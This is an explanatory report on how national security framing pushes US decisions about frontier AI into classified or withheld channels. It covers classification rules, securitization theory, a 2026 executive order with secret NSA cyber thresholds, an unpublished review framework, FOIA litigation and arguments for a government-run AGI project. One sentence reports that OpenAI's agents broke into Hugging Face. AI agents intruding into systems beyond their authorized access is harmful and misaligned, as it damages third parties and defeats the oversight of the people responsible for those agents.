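# Secrecy and classified channels in state decisions about advanced AI

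## How national security framing moves a decision into secret channels

Governments decide whether developers must test an advanced AI model before releasing it, which countries may buy the chips used to train it, and whether the state should build such systems itself. In a democracy, most decisions like these pass through public channels. An agency publishes a draft rule and takes comments, a legislature holds hearings and votes, and a company that loses can go to court and read the government's reasons. But small groups of vetted officials in the executive branch make the decisions about war plans, spies and nuclear weapons, and the law punishes people who reveal those decisions.

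As AI models have become useful for hacking and for military work, some decisions about them have started to take the second route. The United States is the main case, because many of the leading developers are American and because the country's secrecy rules are mostly public. One clause of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, is a good example. Under it the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government codes, decides through a classified process which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". (A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at the time.)

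National security framing means presenting an issue as a threat to the state, so that security agencies take charge of it under exceptional procedures. Secrecy depends on older rules about who may know what, not on the framing alone.

### Classified, withheld and born secret

Presidents have written most of the rules on classified information by executive order, without a vote in Congress. Information is classified when an authorized official formally marks it as secret, under such an order or a statute, so that nobody may disclose it to people without a security clearance. Franklin Roosevelt issued the first order on classification in 1940, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Classification Policy and Procedure*. The current framework is *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009.

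The order sets three levels of classification based on the harm expected from a leak. "Confidential" covers information whose disclosure could damage national security, "Secret" covers serious damage, and "Top Secret" covers "exceptionally grave" damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, two of which fit AI easily: scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure.

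The order also requires that the government own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. It therefore covers the NSA's measurement of a company's model but not the company's own discovery about that model, held on its own servers.

Most classification requires little new judgment. An employee who summarizes a secret document copies its marking to the summary without needing authority to classify, and agencies write guides that list in advance which elements of a subject are secret. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) reports 23,421,098 classification actions by executive agencies in fiscal year 2008, a record at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* puts the cost of the system at $8.8 billion for fiscal 2009, excluding the intelligence agencies.

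When officials classify information, they set a date for the secrecy to end. If they cannot name an earlier date, the default is ten years, which they can extend to 25. Some information, such as the identities of human sources and key weapon designs, is protected for longer. Leading AI models change several times a year, so even under the ten-year default, the public learns the reasoning behind a decision long after anyone could act on it.

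A security clearance is an official finding that the government may trust a person with classified information up to a given level. A clearance alone does not give access to every file at that level. Under the 2009 order, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that they require the specific information for a lawful government task. Executive branch officials decide who has a need to know, which matters when Congress seeks access.

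Access to classified information can be restricted in two ways beyond its classification level. Intelligence agencies keep material about particular sources and methods, known as sensitive compartmented information (SCI), in separate compartments, and a person with a Top Secret clearance still needs admission to each one. Special access programs are more restrictive. Only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one without the president's authorization. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that normal rules will not protect it. The Information Security Oversight Office, which audits the classification system, can inspect these programs, but for the most sensitive ones an agency may admit only the office's director.

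Officials choose to keep plenty of information from the public without classifying it, such as an unpublished test report or a memo that an agency prefers not to release. Some of this withheld information carries labels such as "sensitive but unclassified". Kaiser (2008) noted in *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* that these labels rest largely on executive directives. Because withheld information is not classified, an uncleared congressional aide can read a withheld report if the agency hands it over, and an official can release it without a declassification procedure.

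The 2009 executive order leaves Restricted Data entirely to the US Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, which is stricter than anything in the order. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. On its face, the statute applies whether or not the author works for the government.

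No statute comparable to the Atomic Energy Act covers AI. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study by two researchers who favor restricting dangerous AI, treats the Act as the ready precedent if Congress wanted such a law, since it would cover private research.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

The standard theory of this framing comes from international relations. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde of the Copenhagen School named the process securitization. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), it begins when someone with authority, the "securitizing actor", declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing, or "referent object", is often the state, but it can be an economy or a religious community. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor gains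 license to take emergency measures outside the normal political rules. If the audience doesn't accept it, the attempt is only a "securitizing move".

The theory treats the declaration as a speech act, a term that goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin. He held that some utterances, such as "I do" at a wedding, change the world as well as describe it. Deaths alone do not make something a security issue. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but of the two, only terrorism has led to mass surveillance and wars.

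A threat can be securitized and still be real. A model that can break into a power grid could be one example. Some critics of the Copenhagen School, which generally prefers to move issues back into ordinary politics, argue that the climate crisis is dire enough to be treated as a security issue.

Securitization theory fits AI awkwardly because it describes emergency measures that break the normal rules, and classification doesn't break them. Floyd, in *Extraordinary or ordinary measures*, counts a measure as non-exceptional if existing, non-emergency law already permits it. By that test, classifying an AI evaluation as Secret is not exceptional. Later scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, look for securitization in bureaucratic routine as well as in declared crises. Their version seems to fit AI better, because assigning a question about AI to a security agency is enough to take it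 out of public debate, without suspending any law.

### The move in six steps

In the United States the move can run through six steps. They need not come in this order, and a decision can stop partway.

The first step, naming a threat, has largely happened with AI, and companies have done some of the naming. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, cites Vice President Vance's warning to European allies about partnering with authoritarian regimes and finds the same language throughout the AI companies' submissions on the federal AI Action Plan. It objects that this framing turns choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival". But the companies were mostly arguing against regulation. Amazon, for instance, wrote that open markets best served the country's security interests. Naming a threat is therefore not enough by itself to predict whether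 secrecy will follow, because people can use the same threat to keep the government out.

**A security agency takes the lead.** This step probably does the most to move a decision into secret channels. Civilian bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, routinely publish their work. A security agency has cleared staff, closed networks and officials with written authority to classify. Pozen points out that intelligence officers tend to share backgrounds, objectives and strong norms of secrecy. He illustrates the effect with an imagined CIA plot to kill a foreign leader. If only the CIA's leadership and the White House know, the plot will probably go ahead. If a few Justice Department lawyers also know, they may well try to stop it, because their main job is to enforce the law. The choice of lead agency therefore partly determines which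 objections officials will raise.

Criteria and results become classified, sometimes for good reasons. A published threshold for dangerous hacking ability might show an adversary which attacks the government fears most or where its defenses are thin. Once a classification guide lists the threshold, every later document that repeats it must carry the same marking. Officials may also classify a set of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something they don't reveal separately. Outsiders may then learn that a model passed or failed but be unable to judge whether the test was any good.

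The 2009 order bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. These limits are hard to enforce. Someone who already holds the information may challenge its status, and appeals go to a panel of senior officials from six parts of the executive branch, including the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the National Archives. If the panel rules against an agency, the agency's head can appeal to the president, and the information stays secret in the meantime. A researcher who has never seen the document cannot bring such a challenge, but she can ask for a declassification review if she can describe the document she wants.

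**Jurisdiction in Congress shifts.** When a subject becomes classified, the committees that can read the material become the ones that can act on it, even if Congress never votes to reassign the subject. These are mainly the armed services committees and the two intelligence committees, which oversee the intelligence agencies largely in closed session.

*The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (ClearanceJobs, 2023) explains that members of Congress need no clearance because they are elected to a constitutional office, and that the president and federal judges need none either. What members see depends largely on their committee assignments, which party leaders control. According to an Air Force instruction quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, members of the defense committees have access to all of the Pentagon's special access programs except a few of "extreme sensitivity",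 called waived programs, while members of the intelligence committees have access only to the intelligence programs. For the most sensitive covert actions, the president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight.

A member of Congress without informed staff is in a weak position on a technical subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress*, aides generally need both a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement, and the House and Senate typically cap how many personal aides in each office can hold a clearance. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, finds that aides often lack the clearances to read material that the members they work for are entitled to see.

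The appendix to POGO's *Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances* (2020) reproduces a Senate rule that let senators seek extra personal staff with SCI access only if they sat on Armed Services, Foreign Relations, Homeland Security, or one of two appropriations subcommittees. The list omits the Commerce Committee, which handles science and technology policy. The rule also leaves the need-to-know decision with the executive agency that holds the secret, so an agency under scrutiny has some say over which aides can examine it. *How Should Congress Manage Staff Access to Secrets*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, mentions reports that a bipartisan majority of senators asked for one aide with top-level access in every office.

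The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, but its first exemption covers records that are properly classified under an executive order. Another covers records that a statute keeps secret, such as Restricted Data. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an agency may classify a document even after someone has requested it, provided the government has never officially released it and a senior official directs or takes part in the decision, which must be made document by document. If a record's existence is itself secret, the agency can decline to confirm or deny that it has the record.

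A requester who is refused a classified document can sue. Since 1974, judges have had express power to read the document in private and decide for themselves whether it is properly classified. But they give substantial weight to the agency's sworn explanation of the harm disclosure would cause, and the agency usually wins.

Courts defer to the executive on national security in matters well beyond information requests. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a civil service board could not second-guess the Navy's refusal to clear a worker at a submarine facility, because predicting who might leak is the executive's job. The 2009 executive order on classification creates no enforceable rights, so a lawsuit cannot rest on a breach of the order alone.

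The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The leading case began in 1948, when a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report surfaced about half a century later. It described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment.

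Judges are much less deferential when the government tries to stop a private person from publishing. Mark and Scher conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would count as a "classic prior restraint" on speech, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Their main software precedent is a 1990s suit in which a programmer challenged export licensing rules for encryption software. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law is unsettled. For now, the government would find it harder to keep a university's AI research secret than its own judgments about AI.

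### Shallow and deep secrets

A decision that has gone through all six steps may still be more or less hidden, and Pozen's article distinguishes shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens understand that officials are keeping something from them and can roughly estimate what it is. It is deep when a small group of similar officials conceals the secret's existence, so that nobody else can check or influence what they do with it.

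His example of a shallow secret is a set of photographs of detainee abuse that the public knew an agency was withholding. People had not seen the pictures, but they could argue about them, demand their release and sue for it. His example of a deep secret, taken from the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, is the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Everyone knew that the country was at war and that the military had secrets, but hardly anyone could have guessed at this one, so nobody outside the government could object.

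The wartime case also shows that the line between deep and shallow secrets is blurry. The public knew that the government had secret weapons projects but not that it was building an atomic bomb, so the depth of the secret depends on how narrowly one describes it. Pozen prefers to place secrets on a continuum, according to how many people know, what kinds of people they are, how much they know and how early they learn it. A program known to Congress but not to the public falls somewhere in the middle. Timing matters because disclosure after officials have acted comes too late for anyone to influence the decision. By these tests the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models is a fairly shallow secret, since anyone can read in a published order that it exists and who sets it.

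Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that the Freedom of Information Act works far better on shallow secrets than on deep ones, because requesters have trouble asking for records they don't know exist. *Secret Law* (2018), a law article on legal rules that the government keeps from the public, begins its principles for reform with a similar idea, that there should be no secrets about the scope of secret law. But the law professor Condon has written about shallow secrets that conceal illegal or possibly illegal government acts, where the public knows that something is being withheld and still cannot obtain it.

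## US decisions about frontier AI that are now classified or unpublished

US officials kept part of their AI policy secret before Donald Trump returned to office. On October 24, 2024, Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He published the main text but kept an annex classified, which covered topics such as countering adversaries' use of AI. The published part split the testing of new models between civilian and security agencies. The AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, would be AI companies' main point of contact and would test their models before and after release if the companies agreed. The NSA would develop its own classified tests of how much a model could help a hacker, and the results would not be public.

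Trump revoked the Biden executive order behind this memorandum on January 20, 2025. Later that year his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which kept testing models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 Trump gave the NSA a much larger role.

### The order and memorandum of June 2026

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 of June 2 gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a review of new AI models. They had to develop a classified benchmarking process to test models' "advanced cyber capabilities", set the threshold for covered frontier models, and design a voluntary framework for developers to submit their models. Trump required the tests to be secret, but he did not require the framework to be either secret or published.

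The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cyber agency CISA and Pentagon officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, had a consulting role in designing the system, but Trump did not give it one in setting the threshold. The text lets a developer "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether its model qualifies, but Trump named no official who has to answer. Because the threshold concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it.

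Once a model qualifies, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These are outside organizations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, that the developer and the government choose together. They get the model early so that they can find and fix their own weaknesses. News reports often describe the 30 days as the month before public release, but the public release may come later.

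Trump's order also bars reading section 3 as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing a model. A company can therefore ignore the whole process without breaking the order. But this limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have under other laws.

Three days later Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes its instruction to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals". Systems that security agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operate within the law. The memorandum also directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the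 NSA's director to help companies secure their data centers and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service expects this help to include shared information, joint testing and technical support.

The wording of NSPM-11 is public, since the Congressional Research Service quotes it in a public report, but agencies' actions under it will be harder to see. A joint test by the NSA and a company would produce government information about a model's weaknesses, which officials could classify. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may oversee this work, but its summary mentions no duty to report to Congress.

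### Eighteen days without two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration used one of those existing powers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent a directive to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The fullest account is the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in its lawsuit for the administration's AI records. According to the complaint, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and it suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau relied on an export control power it had never before used to control access to an AI model.

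Mythos 5 became available again first, to a limited set of organizations that government agencies had designated trusted partners. On June 30, 18 days after the directive, the bureau lifted all its controls on both models.

Protect Democracy is suing the bureau, so its account gives one side of a legal dispute. The Congressional Research Service confirms its central claim. In July it listed "requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier AI model showing advanced cyber capabilities" among the administration's other approaches to AI. It mentions only one model, while the complaint names two, and it doesn't mention the ninety minutes or the dates.

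The suspension was publicly visible because customers around the world lost access. But when Protect Democracy sued in September, officials had not published the names of the trusted partners who got Mythos 5 back early or the criteria for choosing them. The group also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners that the government had vetted. It makes that claim "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they think something is true but cannot yet prove it.

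### A framework that companies could read but not photograph

On July 14, the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse Trump had ordered for sharing information about software vulnerabilities. The short press release named no participating company and cited no legal authority. The program's information sharing appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share data on cyber threats. That protection was due to lapse on September 30, so Congress was weighing whether to renew a legal shield for a program whose terms, according to Protect Democracy, it had not seen.

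Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that officials had finished the voluntary framework for reviewing models by their deadline but would not describe its contents or say who had seen them. The same day, according to the complaint, an unnamed official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In this report's terms, the framework was withheld. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) likewise distinguished the benchmarks and thresholds, which were classified, from the framework, which was neither classified nor public.

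OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft of the White House's AI framework. On August 4 officials took invited companies through the final version. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that firms without an invitation still did not know what it contained, and that it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

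Outsiders know about the text from people who attended. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, the framework applies to closed models, whose weights developers keep private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. Developers would keep a model under review in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Officials from several agencies would share the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their public form, not early versions.

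In September a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials had not let anyone scan or photograph the final document, so the companies were "essentially relying on memory". The document had no process for publicly reporting incidents that advanced models cause before release, an issue that became pressing after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July. One participant summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", and participants still didn't know how to start a review or who would conduct it.

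That remark raises a doubt about the NSA's classified threshold, which on paper determines which models the government reviews. If the companies still had no usable definition a month after the deadline, either officials had not shared the threshold with them or models were being selected for review through informal understandings instead. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), people close to the process attributed the secrecy to national security and to the expectation that the framework would keep changing along with the technology. The second reason justifies labeling a document as a draft more than hiding it. The secrecy also created a problem for the program itself. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that companies without a briefing would not volunteer, because they didn't know what they would be volunteering for.

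### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7 Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department's export control bureau and the Treasury. It asked for the framework, the participants, the terms and the legal authority. It did not request the NSA's benchmarks and thresholds, and wrote in its complaint that it "does not seek classified information". The agencies produced nothing, and the group sued on September 1. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order the agencies to release all non-exempt records by September 30, with an index justifying whatever they withheld.

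The Office of Science and Technology Policy answered within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the conversation.

The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and released none of them. It cites a letter and index dated October 30 that Protect Democracy posted online. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but its page counts add up and its account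 is consistent with The Information's.

| Records withheld | Date (2026) | Pages | Grounds under the Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | Classified; secret under another statute; internal or privileged |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | Internal or privileged |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | Classified; secret under another statute; confidential business information |

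The first row contradicts what the official told reporters in August, since the national security exemption applies only to classified records. Somebody may have classified the framework after August 3, which the 2009 order allows even after a request has arrived. Or the seven pages may always have contained classified material, such as a threshold, and the official spoke imprecisely. Either way, the government now claims that a document it showed to company staff on August 4 could do "grave damage to national security" if disclosed.

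The claim that the framework is internal or privileged looks weaker. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers as internal when an agency had exchanged them with outsiders pursuing their own interests. AI companies marked up a draft of this framework, though the government might reply that the July 31 file is an internal version. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the grounds.

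Even without the contents of the emails, their dates show that officials were already telling labs on June 25 which partners they had cleared, five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the choice. According to the government, the names came from confidential customer lists submitted by the companies, which apparently proposed partners for officials to approve.

The draft order in the second row is the only record the government produced when asked about legal authority. The public therefore has only the president's general citation of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" at the top of Executive Order 14409, with no explanation of which laws those are.

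### One model, from the lab to the public

Suppose that Larkspur, an invented American company, finishes training a closed model in January 2027. Its engineers find that the model can break into practice networks that its predecessor could not. Larkspur wants to give the model to twelve banks and power companies on March 1 and to everyone in April. The steps in this example follow the order's text and the reported contents of the framework.

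Larkspur first has to work out whether the model is covered. It has its own test results and, if any of its staff attended the August meeting, their recollection of the framework. It does not know the threshold unless the government has shared it, which the order permits "as appropriate". The NSA knows the threshold but has not seen the model. Members of the congressional armed services and intelligence committees could ask the NSA for the threshold in a closed session, but the order does not require anyone to brief them. The public knows that a threshold exists and who sets it.

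Larkspur could stop here and release the model. Nobody outside the company would know it had skipped the review, except perhaps officials who had been expecting a call.

If Larkspur volunteers its model for review, the government has access from January 30, and the NSA runs its secret tests. Larkspur knows that the review is happening and can see in its own logs who has used the model. It may or may not learn the score, which is classified, but it may publish its own results. Congress gets no automatic notice. Neither the government nor Larkspur has to publish the results or even say that a review took place, so the public hears about it only if somebody chooses to talk. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed in September that his company had submitted its Astra model, and that he called the process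 "productive".

In February Larkspur sends in its list of twelve customers, and an official approves nine by email. Larkspur may not know why the other three were rejected, but the National Cyber Director's office does. The published documents do not show what the NSA knows about the choice. A bank that was left out may not know there was a list. Anyone who requests the email will probably get the same answer Protect Democracy got. A member of Congress who wants it will have to press the White House, since the order gives no committee a right to see it.

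In April, Larkspur will be free to release the model whatever the NSA found, because the order gives the government no veto. But the Commerce Department took ninety minutes to act in June 2026, so the company has good reason to agree quietly if officials ask for a delay. Customers would then see only that the product was late.

If the NSA had instead scored the model below the threshold, everything would look the same outside the government and the company. A reader of the news in April could not tell whether a model had passed a demanding test, had fallen below the threshold, or came from a company that had never contacted the government. Congress could find out if a member with access to the material knew enough to ask about Larkspur.

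### The civilian testers stop publishing

CAISI used to supply some of the missing information by publishing evaluations of certain AI systems, including a 2025 report on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it stopped during 2026. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then, OpenAI was also urging policymakers to give the center more money and support.

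The Associated Press also reports that officials at the center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for this is weaker than for the end of publication, because it comes from two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

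The center was already weak. In April officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now acting director. In the autumn the center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now.

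No rule had ever required the center to publish its evaluations. The Congressional Research Service notes that its parent institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the institute access to major models before and after release, did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The government may therefore have more access to unreleased models than it did in 2024, while the public sees fewer results. Nothing suggests that the center's unpublished evaluations are classified rather than simply withheld.

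Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with about eight times the center's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. In late 2024 it joined the American institute in publishing tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It gives away its testing software, Inspect, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across the models it had tested. But when it described its approach to evaluations in 2024, it said it would publish only a selection of results and keep sensitive details confidential. No British statute requires it to publish either, so the difference between the two countries results from officials' choices.

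China's decisions about AI are harder to see into overall, but Chinese developers can look up more about the test their chatbots must pass than American developers can about the NSA's. Since 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which publishes lists of the services it has registered. A public technical document from 2024 set out how many test questions a company needs and what pass rate it must reach. Most of those questions concern forbidden political content and similar matters, not hacking.

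Outsiders learn much less about individual test results or the reasons for a refusal. They have mainly speeches, procurement notices and guesswork to go on about military use, or about whether the leadership has ever held back a dangerous model. A revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, also requires agencies to protect "work secrets", sensitive information that falls short of a state secret and resembles what American agencies call "sensitive but unclassified" information.

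### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that will coordinate federal AI policy. At a White House meeting on September 29, six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits. The accord is public, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as one page long. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

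Clayton's appointment is the clearest case yet of a security agency taking the lead on AI in general. The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 covers hacking, while the Force's subjects, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, include financial services, farming, the water supply, biosecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. The Force will also consider whether the law should require AI labs to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

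The Force's membership is more mixed than its chairman's post suggests. The reported charter names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies. Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve, both of which publish a great deal, as models for managing risk.

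What the public knows about the charter comes from press reports, because the White House has released little detail. The Force has 120 days to report, a period that ends on February 1, 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement, or somewhat later if counted from when he formally established the Force. The report goes to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and nobody has promised to publish it. The president's science adviser also had to send Trump a draft legal definition of "super intelligence" by late November. The definition could change what existing AI laws cover, and Arnold & Porter note that the order does not specify whether the draft will be made public.

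Control of Congress will have changed by the time the Force reports. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised a wide range of investigations into AI companies and the administration's dealings with them. From January those chairs can subpoena the framework, the partner lists and the Force's report, though the president can respond by claiming executive privilege.

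## The case for a secure, government-led AI project

In 2026 the Trump administration left private companies to build frontier models. Officials tested models, vetted some customers and once made a company suspend two products, but they did not run the labs. Some writers think the state will eventually have to run them and keep much of the work secret.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. By the time the essays appeared, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. He therefore had a financial interest in the future he forecast.

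His chapter *IV. The Project* is mainly a prediction that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. But he also thinks such a project is the best of several bad options. Together with his security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, it gives this argument:

1. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, will decide the military balance.
2. Rival states will try to steal the model weights and the methods used to produce them.
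3. Private companies cannot keep out a major state's spies.
4. A government can, if it vets the staff, guards the sites and classifies the work.
5. A lead that nobody can steal gives the country time to make its systems safe.

### Keeping out a state's spies

Aschenbrenner puts superintelligence in the same class as nuclear weapons. He expects it to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. Nobody can check this, because no such system exists. But a much weaker claim would still justify tight security. If a model can break into a power grid, the government has good reason to keep copies away from hostile states, whether or not the model could win a war. The stronger claim matters more to whether the government should run the whole effort.

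Spies could steal a model's weights or the "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods that labs use to train better models. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the methods needed protection sooner than the weights, because the weights of that year's models would soon be out of date, while the labs were already working out how to build AGI.

He roughly estimates that better methods make training more efficient by half an order of magnitude a year, so the same result takes about a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. At that rate, a country that kept four years of gains to itself could match a rival with a hundred times as much computing power. He guesses that US export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold, so one year of leaked methods would cancel out the controls' effect.

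The calculation assumes that Chinese labs find none of these improvements on their own. The more progress they make independently, the smaller the lead that secrecy can protect.

The public evidence of theft is weaker than the claims about it. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to build and secure such a project, China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen making a similar claim, but Andreessen called it an assumption. Aschenbrenner's concrete example is the 2024 arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google. Any better evidence officials hold is probably classified, so voters have to take the claims of theft partly on trust.

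Aschenbrenner gives two reasons why companies cannot protect themselves. First, they lack the skill. An unnamed security expert told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Second, they compete with each other. If security measures slow a lab's research by 10 percent, its competitors overtake it, even though the country would be far better off with every lab working at 90 percent speed than with every secret stolen.

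Competition is a weak reason for a government project, because Congress could impose the same security rules on every lab. The case therefore rests on the claim that companies lack the skill to secure their labs, which some people in the industry are trying to disprove. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a co-leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force described about 40 people from across the industry working to give American labs the option of reaching that level within three years. Level 5 is the think tank RAND's term for defenses that could withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. The forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* says the companies are far from that standard and warns that reaching it would slow safety research along with their other work. It also argues that spies could cause a catastrophe by sabotage, without stealing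 anything.

Aschenbrenner's own list of what level 5 might require is severe:

- data centers with no connection to outside networks, guarded like military bases
- researchers working in SCIFs, the sealed rooms in which officials handle intelligence secrets
- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the job
- approval from several people before anyone runs code
- continual attempts by the NSA to break in

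He argues that only the government has the authority and experience to do all this. He admits that its record is imperfect, and his list of successful hacks by states includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the US government.

A government project would also bring the labs' own discoveries under classification rules, because the labs would work under government contract. People who steal trade secrets for a foreign state already face up to 15 years in prison under federal law. Classification rules would also cover an employee who told a journalist about the work, even if no foreign state or profit were involved.

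Aschenbrenner wants the computers that run finished models to have the same protection as those that train them. A company would struggle to sell access to a model on a sealed network, so the public would probably lose access to the best models for a while. He expects civilian products to follow, much as Boeing built bombers for the military before using the technology in the 707 airliner.

### Time for safety, and a chain of command

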